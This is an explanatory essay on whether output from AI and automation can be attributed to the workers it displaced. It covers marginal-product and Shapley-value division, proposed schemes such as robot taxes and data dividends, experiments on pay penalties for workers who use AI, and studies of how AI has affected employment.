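# Can automated output be attributed to the individual workers it displaced?

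## What would it mean to pay displaced workers for the output that replaced them?

Paying displaced workers for automated output would mean giving people a continuing share of what a machine or AI system produces after it takes over their work. The payments would rise and fall with the machine's production and last as long as it ran, unlike severance pay, which is normally based on a worker's salary and years of service and then ends. Legislators, economists and the heads of some AI companies have proposed versions of the idea, and they disagree about who should get the money and why.

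A hypothetical firm settles insurance claims for insurers. Ten claims handlers read the files, decide what each policy covers, and approve or refuse payment. Each handler costs the firm $60,000 a year, or $600,000 for the ten. The firm then licenses an AI system for $200,000 a year, dismisses the ten handlers, and still settles the same number of claims for the same fees. Its costs fall by $400,000 a year. Someone proposes that the ten handlers should receive a share.

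Real insurers are making similar cuts, though usually more gently. Ergo, an insurer owned by Munich Re, plans to cut about 1,000 telephony and claims processing posts in Germany by the end of 2030, partly because of AI. The company has ruled out forced redundancies, according to Claims Journal's *Munich Re Unit to Cut 1,000 Positions as AI Takes Over Jobs* (2026). Allianz Partners, a travel and assistance insurer, also cites AI for its plan to cut 1,500 to 1,800 posts across Europe. It expects to do so through severance agreements, early retirement and similar options, according to Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026).

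### What a scheme has to establish

Anyone who wants to pay the ten handlers has to establish whom the system displaced, how much value it adds, and what share of that value belongs to each person.

Displacement here means the loss of a person's job, hours, pay or job prospects because a machine or AI system does the work. Official statistics use a narrower definition, which covers only lost jobs and does not mention machines. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), a displaced worker is someone aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because the employer closed or moved, had too little work, or abolished the position or shift. All ten handlers would count because the firm abolished their positions, as would people whose posts disappeared in a merger. The definition would exclude a handler whom the firm kept on at half her hours.

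Paying only the workers a firm displaced would leave out the person it would have hired next year. Recamara reports in *Chubb CEO signals significant workforce reductions as AI strategy accelerates* that the insurer expects AI to reduce its workforce significantly, but largely through natural turnover. A company that shrinks this way may dismiss nobody, and much of the loss then falls on applicants who never learn that a job would have existed. Displacement can also affect people at other firms. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026), workers whose tasks AI can do compete with it on price, so their wages fall as AI becomes more productive, regardless of how many of them it displaces.

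It is hard to tell from a firm's accounts how much value the system adds. A firm's value added is its sales minus what it paid other firms for inputs, and it is the sum available to workers, owners and the state. Suppose the claims firm earns $2 million in fees and spends $500,000 on rent, software and other purchases, so its value added is $1.5 million. After the switch, it also pays a $200,000 licence fee, which lowers value added to $1.3 million even though profit before tax rises by $400,000. The fee is recorded as sales at the company that supplies the AI. An official using the firm's accounts to measure the system's contribution would see value added fall and profit rise, and would have to decide whether to count the supplier's revenue too.

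The answer also depends on what would have happened without the automation. If the firm would otherwise have kept its handlers, the system saves it $400,000 a year. But if it was about to send the work to a contractor abroad for $350,000, the system saves only $150,000, and the AI caused the ten handlers no loss, because they would have lost their jobs anyway. Nobody observes what would have happened. The firm knows most about its own plans, but it has an interest in how others describe them.

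Dividing the value among people requires attribution, which means assigning a stated share of output, or of a job loss, to a particular person or cause. The supplier's model, the firm's old files and the remaining staff who deal with appeals all help to settle a claim. Formulas exist for splitting such a joint product. One of them, the Shapley value, averages each contributor's added output over every order in which the group could form. But these formulas need data that firms rarely have. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) notes that the economic models behind robot taxes leave open how to measure a machine's share of a firm's output in practice.

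### The firm's saving, society's gain and the workers' loss

A proposal to share "the gains from automation" can refer to quite different amounts of money. The claims firm saves $400,000 a year. Suppose that seven of the handlers find other work at $45,000 and three find none. The seven lose $15,000 each and the three lose $60,000 each, for a total of $285,000 a year. Seven in ten is close to the US re-employment rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 66.1 percent of workers displaced between 2023 and 2025 from jobs they had held for at least three years were back in work in January 2026. Among those who had moved from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, so losses are very uneven.

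Society's gain is a third amount. The same claims get settled as before, so the economy gains only what the seven produce in their new jobs, less the resources that the AI uses up. If their new pay matches what they produce, and the licence fee matches the cost of running the system, the sum is:

Society's gain = $315,000 − $200,000 = $115,000 a year

Subtracting the workers' loss from the firm's saving gives the same figure. Well over half of the firm's $400,000 saving is therefore income that has moved from the handlers to the owners. A more expensive licence can make the result negative. If it cost $500,000 a year, the firm would still save $100,000 and would still automate, but the handlers would lose $285,000, leaving society as a whole $185,000 worse off.

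The handlers' old pay helps to explain the gap. The seven earned $15,000 more than they could get elsewhere, an excess that economists call a rent. Replacing a worker who earns a rent saves the firm her whole wage, but her labour is worth less than that in other uses. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that this effect offset 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation in the United States between 1980 and 2016. Their estimate covers the whole economy and mostly older machines, so it gives no figure for any one AI system, but it suggests that a firm's saving can be a poor guide to how much there is to share.

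The example has so far held prices and the volume of work constant, but in practice both change. If rival firms license the same system, competition may force fees down by, say, $300,000. The claims firm then keeps only $100,000 of its saving, and the rest goes to insurers and perhaps to their policyholders. Cheaper service may also bring in more work, and the firm may need people for new tasks, such as checking the refusals that the system issues. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, separates these forces into a displacement effect, in which capital takes over human tasks; a productivity effect, which raises the demand for labour; and a reinstatement effect, in which technology creates new jobs. *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger,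 2025) recounts that in earlier waves of automation, lower costs raised real incomes and increased demand for labour, and the lasting effects were more on the distribution of earnings than on total employment. Even so, a particular displaced handler may not benefit, since the new job may go to somebody else.

Lost wages also mean lost customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a sector of N equal firms whose workers buy the sector's products. For each worker it replaces, a firm saves *s* = *w* − *c*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. New jobs or benefits replace a fraction η of the wage, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income in the sector. Spending there drops by:

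ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

In the handlers' case, the firm saves $40,000 per handler, while the average handler loses $28,500 of income. With λ at one half, a value that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use for illustration, the handler spends $14,250 less in the sector. If the sector has ten firms, only a tenth of that, $1,425, comes out of the firm's own revenue, and its rivals bear the rest. Claims handlers do not really spend half their income on what their old employer's industry sells, so the amounts matter less than the mechanism, which is that the firm that automates keeps the whole saving but bears only a fraction of the fall in demand.

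In Jackson and Kanik's model, the wages of replaceable workers fall, but total output grows enough that taxes and transfers can still leave every group of workers better off than before. However, the model assumes that all displaced workers find other tasks, at lower pay. It therefore doesn't cover the three handlers who found no work, who account for $180,000 of the $285,000 loss.

### Contribution, loss and common ownership

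Advocates of a share give at least three reasons, often in the same speech, and the reasons support paying different people. Suppose the claims firm must pay out $100,000 a year.

On the contribution claim, the firm owes a worker a share because her work or data helped to build the machine. Suppose the supplier adapted its system to the firm by training it on ten years of claim files, written in equal numbers by forty handlers. The forty include the ten who lost their jobs and others who retired or moved away long before the system arrived, and all of them have the same claim. The ten keep theirs after they are dismissed. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) describes creators in a similar position, who lose sales to an AI model and continue to supply it with content they have already produced. If one of the ten had joined the firm only a month before the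 switch, she would have lost her job like the others but contributed almost nothing to the system.

Under the loss claim, a worker should receive compensation because the machine cost her income, and the amount depends on how much she lost. Who built the system doesn't matter. A handler who quickly finds a better job gets little or nothing, however many files she wrote.

The common-ownership claim is that everyone should have an equal share because the machine depends on shared resources, such as public research and the writing of millions of people. If the $100,000 were divided among the five million adults of one state, each of them, including the ten dismissed handlers, would receive two cents. A fund that drew on thousands of AI systems would pay more, but the handlers would still receive the same amount as everyone else.

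| Person | Contribution claim | Loss claim | Common-ownership claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed handler, still out of work | $2,500 | about $21,000 | 2 cents |
| Dismissed handler, now earning $45,000 | $2,500 | about $5,300 | 2 cents |
| Handler who retired before the system arrived | $2,500 | nothing | 2 cents |
| Applicant whom the firm would have hired | nothing | nothing, unless someone can identify her | 2 cents |
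| Neighbour with no link to the firm | nothing | nothing | 2 cents |

The loss column divides the $100,000 among the ten workers in proportion to their lost income. Under the contribution claim, three quarters of the money goes to people the system did not displace.

### The schemes on offer in 2026

Most proposals belong to one of four families. A robot tax is levied on machines or software, or on their use, because they replace labour. One version, the token tax, applies to the use of AI models, measured in tokens, the units of text that models process. A robot tax rests on the loss claim when the revenue goes to displaced workers. Data dividends are payments to people whose data or work went into training or running an AI system, and they rest on the contribution claim. Worker-linked equity gives workers shares or rights to profits. It rests on the contribution claim if they receive it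 for working at the firm, and on the loss claim if they receive it for losing their jobs there. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns can go to citizens or to the public budget, and it rests on the common-ownership claim.

Members of the US Congress are now making all three claims, Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Senator Ron Wyden wants an excise tax that would partly help displaced workers, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a fund that would give Americans shares in AI companies. Representative Sara Jacobs argues that because AI profits from human work, workers deserve "a share of those profits". This is a contribution argument, but the bill she sponsors would spend its tax on creating jobs. Outside Congress, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists several levies on AI use that business figures have suggested.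 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested one of three percent of revenue.

These proposals have become urgent because employers are citing AI as a reason for layoffs. They cited it for 116,175 of the US job cuts announced from January to August 2026, about 22 percent of the total and more than any other reason, according to *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026), a tally by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed staff find new work. In November the share was 28 percent, and the firm's Andy Challenger said that insurers and makers of consumer products had joined technology companies in citing AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, their highest monthly figure on record and slightly above that of November 2008 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Across all industries,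 though, announced cuts for the year to November were down 41 percent on 2025.

Employment in claims handling has fallen much faster than forecasters expected. In 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of US claims adjusters would fall by 5 percent over ten years. TechSpot, citing the Bureau's data, reports that employment fell by 21 percent between May 2025 and May 2026 alone. The figures do not separate jobs lost to AI from jobs lost for other reasons.

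## Can jointly produced output be divided among the people and machines behind it?

Economists have two well-known rules for dividing joint output, which give each contributor either its marginal product or its Shapley value. Given the data, both rules yield exact figures, but these figures differ for a worker whom a machine has replaced. The Shapley figure also depends heavily on which contributors are counted.

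### Marginal products and when they add up

A contributor's marginal product is the output a firm would lose if it removed that contributor and kept everything else the same. John Bates Clark argued in *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899) that under free competition workers and owners of capital tend to receive exactly this amount. Clark wanted to separate what labour produces from what everything used with it produces. He also drew a moral from the result, writing in a passage that Fiorito and Vatiero quote that competition tends to give "to labor what labor creates, to capital what capital creates".

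On this view, a dismissed claims handler is owed nothing more, because her wages already paid her for what she produced, and the AI system's output belongs to its owners. *Marginal Productivity Theory versus* (2025) disputes this. It argues that most critics of the theory have objected only that real markets aren't competitive enough or that marginal products are hard to measure, while accepting that a person's marginal product is what that person produces. But a handler's marginal product is the difference between the firm's output with her and its output without her, and both amounts depend on her colleagues, the software and the files. The firm can use this difference to decide how much she is worth paying, but the difference doesn't show that she alone produced that part of the output.

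The payments also have to add up to the output. In 1894 the English economist Philip Wicksteed, in *An Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws of Distribution*, tried to show that they do. Write output as *F*(*L*, *K*), where *L* is the amount of labour and *K* the number of machines. Each unit of labour receives ∂*F*/∂*L*, the rate at which output rises with a little more labour, and each machine's owner receives ∂*F*/∂*K*. The payments use up the product if:

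*L* × ∂*F*/∂*L* + *K* × ∂*F*/∂*K* = *F*(*L*, *K*)

This result, known as product exhaustion, holds at every scale of production only under constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all the inputs doubles the output. The HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, credits Clark with proving it first, in 1889–91. Fonseca recounts that A. W. Flux noticed in 1894 that Wicksteed had restated a theorem of Leonhard Euler. The proof starts from the definition of constant returns, *F*(*tL*, *tK*) = *tF*(*L*, *K*) for any positive number *t*. Differentiating both sides with respect to *t* and then setting *t* to 1 gives the equation above.

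Suppose output is ten times the square root of *L* × *K*, where *L* is the number of workers and *K* is the number of machines. Four workers and nine machines then make 60 units. The marginal product of a worker is 7.5 units and that of a machine is about 3.33. If output is divided according to these marginal products, the workers get 30 units in total and the machines' owners get the other 30.

Without constant returns to scale, the payments no longer add up to the output. If doubling every input multiplies output by 2 to the power *k*, whatever the starting scale, the payments come to *k* times the output. With *k* at 1.5, a firm that makes 60 units would owe 90. With *k* at 0.5, it would owe 30, and the rule would assign the other 30 to nobody. Software often has increasing returns, because a developer bears most of the cost once and can then serve more customers cheaply, so in a firm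 that runs on AI, paying every input its marginal product may well take more than the firm produces. Wicksteed also grew dissatisfied with this proof. According to the foreword to the 1932 reprint, he added a footnote to later copies saying that his mature views did not rest on the assumption of constant returns, though he never withdrew the proposition.

### When contributions overlap

Clark and Wicksteed had small changes in mind, such as one worker more or less in a large workforce. *Economic essays*, a volume in honour of Clark, warns against applying the idea to whole factors of production. Without labour there would be almost no output, and the same is true of capital and land. If each factor were credited with the output that would vanish without it, the credits would total nearly four times the national product. An AI system that takes over a whole department is a large change of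 this kind.

Suppose a worker alone makes $100 of output a day, a machine alone makes $60, and together they make $220. Removing the worker reduces output by $160, and removing the machine reduces it by $120. These marginal products add up to $280, which is $60 more than the two make together. Working together adds $60 ($220 − $100 − $60), and crediting each with its full marginal product counts that gain twice.

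The problem gets worse as more contributors become essential. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, describe a group that makes $1 if everyone takes part and nothing if anyone stays away. Each member's marginal product is then $1, so a group of two or more doesn't make enough to pay every member that amount.

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), called this kind of work team production. In their example, two men lift heavy cargo into a truck, and the total weight loaded in a day does not show how much each man contributed. They explained the firm as a response to this problem. Someone specialises in watching how the team members behave, pays them accordingly, and keeps whatever remains, which gives that person a reason to watch carefully. In the claims firm, the $400,000 saving goes to the owners because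 their contracts entitle them to the remainder, not because anyone has measured that they or their software produced it.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a way to avoid the double counting. Each contributor's share is the amount it adds when the contributors join one at a time, averaged over all the orders in which they could join.

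| Order of arrival | Worker adds | Machine adds |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, then machine | $100 | $120 |
| Machine, then worker | $160 | $60 |
| Average | $130 | $90 |

The two shares add up to $220. Each contributor gets what it could make alone plus half of the $60 gain from working together. For *n* contributors, the formula that Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, gives is:

φᵢ = Σ [(|*S*| − 1)! × (*n* − |*S*|)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)]

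Here φᵢ is the share of contributor *i*, *S* is any group that includes *i*, |*S*| is its size, and *v*(*S*) is what the group can make. The sum runs over all such groups, and the fraction is the probability that *i* arrives when exactly the rest of *S* is already there.

Only this formula satisfies three axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole output, with nothing for anyone who never changes what a group can make. Symmetry requires that contributors who play the same part receive the same share. Linearity requires that splitting a firm's income from each of two activities separately and adding the results gives the same shares as splitting the total. *Individual contribution and just compensation* (2009), a chapter on the same question, derives the formula without linearity, from the principle that a contributor's share should depend only on its own contributions to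 output.

People who propose sharing automated output favor the Shapley value because the shares always add up to the total and equal contributors get equal shares. But it is hard to calculate for a real firm because it depends on what every possible group of contributors would produce. Ten handlers and one AI system can form 2,048 different groups, counting the empty one, and the claims firm has observed the output of only two of them, the ten handlers without the system and the system without the handlers. If an accountant treats the handlers as interchangeable, the number of cases falls to 22, but then a brilliant handler gets the same share as a careless one.

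The formula also takes ownership as given. One of Shapley's models has a landlord who does no work and peasants who own no land. Suppose there are three peasants, and that one working alone would grow $60 of corn, two would grow $100 and three $120. The landlord's Shapley share is $70 and each peasant's is $16.67. If the landlord instead paid a competitive wage equal to the last peasant's marginal product, each peasant would get $20. Now suppose the harvests are $20, $60 and $120, so that each extra peasant adds more than the one before. The Shapley shares become $50 for the landlord and $23.33 for each peasant, while the marginal-product wage would be $60 each, or $180 in total, which is more than the field yields. As Shapley noted, the wage can be above or below the Shapley share depending on the shape of the production curve. The shares in both cases are the same however the landlord came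 to own the field, and the same is true of a company that owns an AI model.

### What a replaced worker's share would be

In the examples so far, the worker still has a job. Suppose instead that a new machine makes $150 a day alone and the worker can add nothing to it, although she could still make $100 a day alone. Her marginal product is now zero. Wicksteed described a factor's marginal product as the share its owner could insist on by threatening to withdraw it, and withdrawing her labor would no longer reduce output. Her Shapley share, however, is $50, the average of the $100 she adds if she arrives before the machine and the zero she adds if she arrives after it. The machine's share is the remaining $100.

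Her $50 is an odd kind of entitlement. It comes from what she could do if the machine weren't there, and someone who had never worked at the firm but could do the job equally well would have the same claim. If such a person is added and there is only one job to fill, two workers without the machine still make $100. Each worker now adds something only when arriving first of the three, so each gets $33.33. The workers' combined share rises to $66.67 and the machine's falls to $83.33, although nothing about the firm or its output has changed.

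| Who is on the list | Each worker | All workers | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, one machine | $50.00 | $50.00 | $100.00 |
| Two workers, one machine | $33.33 | $66.67 | $83.33 |
| Ten workers, one machine | $9.09 | $90.91 | $59.09 |
| One worker, with the machine counted as software plus a server | $66.67 | $66.67 | $83.33 |

The last row shows that the worker's share also depends on how the machine is listed. If the software and the server are useless without each other and an accountant lists them separately, the worker is more likely to arrive before the machine is complete, and her share rises by a third. An AI company that wanted to pay less would therefore list its system as a single contributor.

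Adding people to one side can reduce that side's combined share. In Shapley's market for gloves, a left and a right glove make a pair worth $1, so one owner of each gets 50 cents. If a second person brings a right glove, the two owners of right gloves get about 17 cents each, or 33 cents together. They compete for the left glove they both need, whereas the workers in the table are alternatives to the machine, and each added worker makes it more likely that a worker arrives first. A longer list of workers therefore reduces the machine owner's share if the machine replaces workers, but can increase it if the machine needs them.

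A displaced worker whose files helped to train the system has a separate argument, because she is one of many contributors to the model, though training data is hard to value. The $50 doesn't measure that contribution, since she would get it even if the machine's designers had never seen her work. It doesn't measure her loss either, since she would get the same amount if she had found a better job the next day.

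### CivicDividendOS and its Factor-Origin Ledger

The most detailed recent plan for putting such calculations into a tax system is CivicDividendOS, which Toqeer Ali Syed and three co-authors set out in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*. Their example is a delivery firm that once had 100 dispatchers and drivers. It now has 30 couriers, 40 AI dispatch agents and 50 delivery robots, and a value added of $1 million a month. The scheme would work as follows:

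1. Every AI agent or robot above a certain size has an activity passport, a record of its owner, jurisdiction, type of task, energy and computing use, and output. The machine has no legal standing, and its owner owes any tax.
2. The Factor-Origin Ledger splits the value added in each piece of work among human labour, AI services, robots, data and other capital. The example assigns them 30, 25, 30, 5 and 10 percent, so AI and robots together account for $550,000.
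3. A classifier sorts the work into substitution, augmentation, new tasks or replacement for safety. It also calculates a displacement score, the estimated probability that human hours fell, given the machines in use and the characteristics of the firm and industry.
4. The contribution base is the value assigned to AI and robots minus allowable costs such as electricity, computing and depreciation. Here the costs are $50,000, which leaves $500,000.
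5. The contribution rate starts from a baseline and rises with displacement, market concentration, environmental costs and lost payroll tax. It falls if the firm retrains workers, shares equity widely, makes its staff more productive or creates new kinds of jobs. The delivery firm starts at 12 percent, pays 5.6 points more for displacement, and gets 3 points off for retraining and 2 for fewer accidents. Its rate is 12.6 percent and its bill is $63,000.
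6. Of that sum, $25,200 goes to lower payroll taxes on the couriers who remain, and $37,800 goes into a public wealth fund. The fund's returns pay for a dividend to all citizens, earnings insurance for displaced workers, education and training, and public services.

The ledger attributes value to classes of factors, not to named workers. It assigns 30 percent to human labour as a whole, which in this firm means the people who still work there. The 70 who left enter the calculation only through the tax rate. If one of them receives earnings insurance, the amount depends on her tenure, training, exposure to automation and fall in wages, not on any part of the $550,000. Syed and his co-authors thus use attribution to decide how much the firm pays, and something close to the loss claim to decide how much a displaced worker gets.

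It is less clear how the ledger would arrive at its percentages. The plan lists several methods, including ablation (switching a model off and measuring how much output falls), Shapley calculations on task logs, and statistical estimates of production. These can give very different results. For the worker who adds nothing to a $150 machine, ablation gives labour no credit, while the Shapley method gives it a third of the output. The plan has no rule for choosing between them. The percentages in the delivery example are assumed, and moving ten points from the machines to the couriers would cut the bill from $63,000 to $50,400. The example also treats all 70 lost jobs as displacement, without estimating how many would have been lost anyway.

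Syed and his co-authors only outline their evaluation, a simulated economy of 10,000 households meant to compare their scheme with six alternatives over 50 years. They list "high-level" findings, such as steadier public revenue and less poverty, but give no numerical results to support them. They acknowledge that attribution would be noisy where people and AI work closely together, and that firms might relabel replacement as augmentation to get the credits.

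### How people judge credit when AI is involved

Whoever applied any of these rules would bring their own sense of who deserves what. Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Penalization Effect*, ran 11 experiments with 3,846 participants to find out whether people pay workers less for using AI. In the simplest experiment, 303 people imagined hiring a graphic designer for an hour's work, having paid others $40 to $60 in the past. Half read that the designer had asked them for permission to use an AI system and that they had agreed. This half offered $33 on average, while those who read nothing about AI offered $47.

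The same pattern appeared when people handed out real money. In one experiment by Kim and colleagues, 140 participants acted as managers and divided a $1 bonus among four gig workers, each of whom had written a short advertisement. The researchers labeled two of the four, chosen at random, "used an AI tool". Those two got 35 cents between them, and the other two got 65. In another experiment, 505 managers each saw one advertisement and could give its writer up to $5. They gave $2.28 on average if they believed the writer had used AI, and $3.27 if they had no such information. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the advertisements.

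The penalty persisted even when productivity rose. When participants read that their employees had become slightly more productive, 79 percent would have raised pay, but only 52 percent would have done so if new AI tools were the main reason. Participants also offered less to a designer working with AI ($35.30) than to one working alone ($48.60), but more to one with a human partner ($53.60). Some may have assumed, however, that the last payment had to cover two people.

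Lower credit explains much of the penalty. Participants in two of the experiments rated how much credit the designer deserved, and in one of them the lower ratings statistically accounted for about $6 of an $11 gap in pay. Lower credit reduced a $100 bonus by about $27 when the bonus was company custom, but by only about $17 when the employment contract specified it.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) finds a similar bias among workers. With money at stake for accuracy, they ranked 20 real profiles of other workers and marked down those who had relied more on AI, even though they knew what it was like to face such judgments. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could pay to reduce the earnings of others who had used a language model. It offers a reason for the bias, which is that many people think rewards should be proportional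 to effort.

These experiments concern people who work with AI, mostly on small online tasks, and Kim and colleagues held effort and quality constant, whereas both would vary in a real workplace. The experiments still give a reason to distrust case-by-case judgment. Compared with an equal split, a random label moved 15 percent of a bonus pool from one pair of workers to the other. If people judge by effort, a handler who left three years ago may also get little credit for the claims the system settles today, though none of the experiments tested such a case.

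### Why the comparison gets weaker every year

Both rules require an estimate of what would have happened without the machine. This is easiest to make on the day of the switch, when the firm knows what the handlers produced last month and what they cost. Clark acknowledged a similar limit. His standards for wages described a society where the quantity of labour and capital, methods of production and consumers' wants had all stopped changing, and he wrote that the standards would be different in ten years.

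Some of the ten handlers would have left the firm anyway. If 15 percent normally leave each year, about four would still have been there after five years and two after ten, but an official can't tell which ones. The firm might also have changed its methods, lost customers or bought a different system two years later, and each possibility makes the estimate depend less on records and more on opinion.

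Suppose also that an upgrade doubles the machine's output from $150 to $300 a day. The replaced worker's Shapley share is still $50, because it depends only on the $100 she could make alone, so she now gets a sixth of the output instead of a third. The Shapley value therefore doesn't give displaced workers a stake in the machine's growth.

The $100 she could make alone is not fixed either. If every firm buys the machine and the price of the work drops by 60 percent, what she could make alone is worth $40 and her share is $20. An official could use the old price instead, but would then be paying her out of revenue the firm no longer earns. Most accountants would say that neither price is a neutral choice, and they have long experience with this kind of problem.

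### Dividing by agreement

Accountants routinely divide amounts that have no true division. A refinery, for example, turns one barrel of crude oil into both petrol and diesel. Suppose it spends $900,000 on crude and sells the petrol for $800,000 and the diesel for $400,000. If it divides the cost in proportion to sales value, it assigns $600,000 to petrol and $300,000 to diesel. If it divides the cost by volume, and the volumes are equal, it assigns $450,000 to each. No experiment could show which is right, since the refinery cannot buy the crude for each product separately, so it picks a method, discloses it and uses it consistently. Depreciation is similar. A firm may write off a fifth of a machine's cost each year without believing that the machine loses exactly a fifth of its value. The Shapley value is also used to divide costs, an application that Malawski includes in *Wartość Shapleya*,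 a survey of the subject.

The best case for paying displaced workers a share of output rests on this attitude. A law or a union contract could require the claims firm to pay its ten dismissed handlers a quarter of its first-year saving, $100,000, and to reduce the payment by a fifth of that amount each year to reflect the weakening comparison. Each handler would get $10,000 in the first year and $30,000 over five. The firm would need its payroll and the supplier's invoice to calculate the payments, but nobody would have to claim that the handlers produced a quarter of the output. Dockworkers on the US Pacific coast and their employers tried to measure what machinery had saved, then settled on a negotiated sum around 1960. Even CivicDividendOS calls for "safe-harbor" accounting rules, standard methods that protect a firm from challenge if it follows them.

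One weakness of the analogy is that a refinery's owners bear the same total cost however it is split between diesel and petrol, whereas giving former employees a quarter of the saving takes money from the owners. An owner can reasonably ask why the share isn't a tenth, and bargaining or legislation has to decide, because measurement can't. Firms would also adapt, for instance by dismissing people a year before buying the system. Even a convention that sets the size of each share may not determine who gets one. The firm's payroll lists the ten handlers it dismissed, but not the applicants it would have hired or the people at rival firms who lost work to its lower prices.

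## Can we identify the workers whom AI displaced?

The ten dismissed handlers are the easiest to identify. When people lose work to automation in ways other than dismissal, economists can often estimate how many were affected without being able to name any of them.

### Five ways to lose work to a machine

When a firm that has adopted AI lays people off, it knows each person's name, job title, length of service and pay, but the cause of the layoffs may be unclear. A firm that buys an AI system in the same year it loses a large client may dismiss people for both reasons.

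A firm can also choose not to replace workers who leave. The loss then falls on the people it would have hired, rather than on those who left. Suppose that 50 people would have applied for one post paying $15,000 a year more than they could earn elsewhere. Each loses a one-in-fifty chance of the job, worth $300 a year. Together they lose $15,000 a year, but no record shows who they are.

Rivals that don't automate may lose business and then staff. If a second claims firm dismisses six people after losing contracts because the first firm charges less, its payroll identifies them, but its files probably list lost business as the reason. An official who wanted to trace the six jobs to AI would have to find out why the insurers switched suppliers.

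A freelancer has clients instead of an employer, so nobody dismisses her when she gets fewer orders. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in highly exposed occupations lost work and earnings after the release of ChatGPT and two image generators. On Upwork, a large online marketplace, writers and others in the occupations most affected by ChatGPT got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that a strong record did not protect them and that some of the best may have lost disproportionately. An official therefore couldn't assume that a good freelancer lost her orders for some reason other than AI. The marketplace has her name and earnings history, but no record of the orders that clients decided not to place.

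AI may also lower pay across an occupation, as in Jackson and Kanik's model. Everyone in the occupation is then harmed, including those who keep their jobs. Their payslips don't show the raise they would have received, so an economist has to estimate the loss as an average.

### Following workers through earlier automation

The Netherlands has some of the best records of what happened to individual workers. Bessen, Goos, Salomons and van den Berge (2023), in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, linked official data on firms' spending on automation services to their workers' employment records from 2000 to 2016. They identified years when automation took up at least three times its usual share of a firm's costs, and followed people who had already worked there for at least three years. They compared these workers with people at firms that automated later, because firms that never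 automate might differ in too many other ways.

Over five years, workers at automating firms lost an average of about a tenth of one year's earnings. Their wage rates hardly changed. The loss came from people leaving the firm and spending time out of work, and it was largest for older workers and those with long service. Benefits replaced only part of the lost earnings. Workers also left more gradually than in a mass layoff, which makes the departures harder to spot.

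An average of this kind doesn't identify the workers who were displaced. Suppose that 20 of a firm's 100 workers would normally leave within five years, and that 28 leave after it automates. Automation then accounts for eight departures, but no record shows which eight of the 28 would otherwise have stayed. With no other information, each of the 28 has a 29 percent chance of having been displaced. A scheme could pay all 28 people 29 percent of a full award. The total would be correct, but the scheme would underpay the eight displaced workers and overpay the other 20.

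A search of the French manufacturers that adopted robots would have missed most of the people the robots harmed. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, studied 55,390 manufacturing firms, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters were large, with about a fifth of all manufacturing employment. After adoption, labour's share of their value added fell, as did production workers' share of their staff. They employed more people overall, while their competitors shrank. A firm's employment fell by about 2.5 percent, or five jobs in a firm of 200, for each rise of ten percentage points in robot adoption among its competitors. Total industry employment fell, even though the adopters had grown.

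Firms that expect to grow may be more likely to buy robots, so the robots may not have caused all of the adopters' growth. Still, the pattern is a problem for any scheme that tries to find displaced workers by starting from the machine's owner. Employment grew at the firms that bought robots, and the people who lost their jobs had worked at other firms.

### Employment since the release of ChatGPT

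The best-known evidence on AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly ADP payroll records covering millions of workers in the United States. The researchers ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared more and less exposed occupations within the same firm, so that firm-wide downturns would not distort the result. They found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to the least exposed. In a November 2025 revision, the estimate was 16 percent. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay changed little.

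The number of young employees can fall without dismissals, because people in their early twenties soon turn 26 or change jobs, and the group shrinks quickly if firms stop hiring. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) tried to separate hiring from departures, using résumés and job postings from about 285,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer junior workers, and they did not dismiss noticeably more.

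A 2026 study by Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, *Labor market impacts of AI*, provides similar evidence. Using a US household survey, they found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations since late 2022. But people aged 22 to 25 were about 14 percent less likely than in 2022 to start a job in one of those occupations. The second finding was barely statistically significant, and both researchers work for a company that sells AI.

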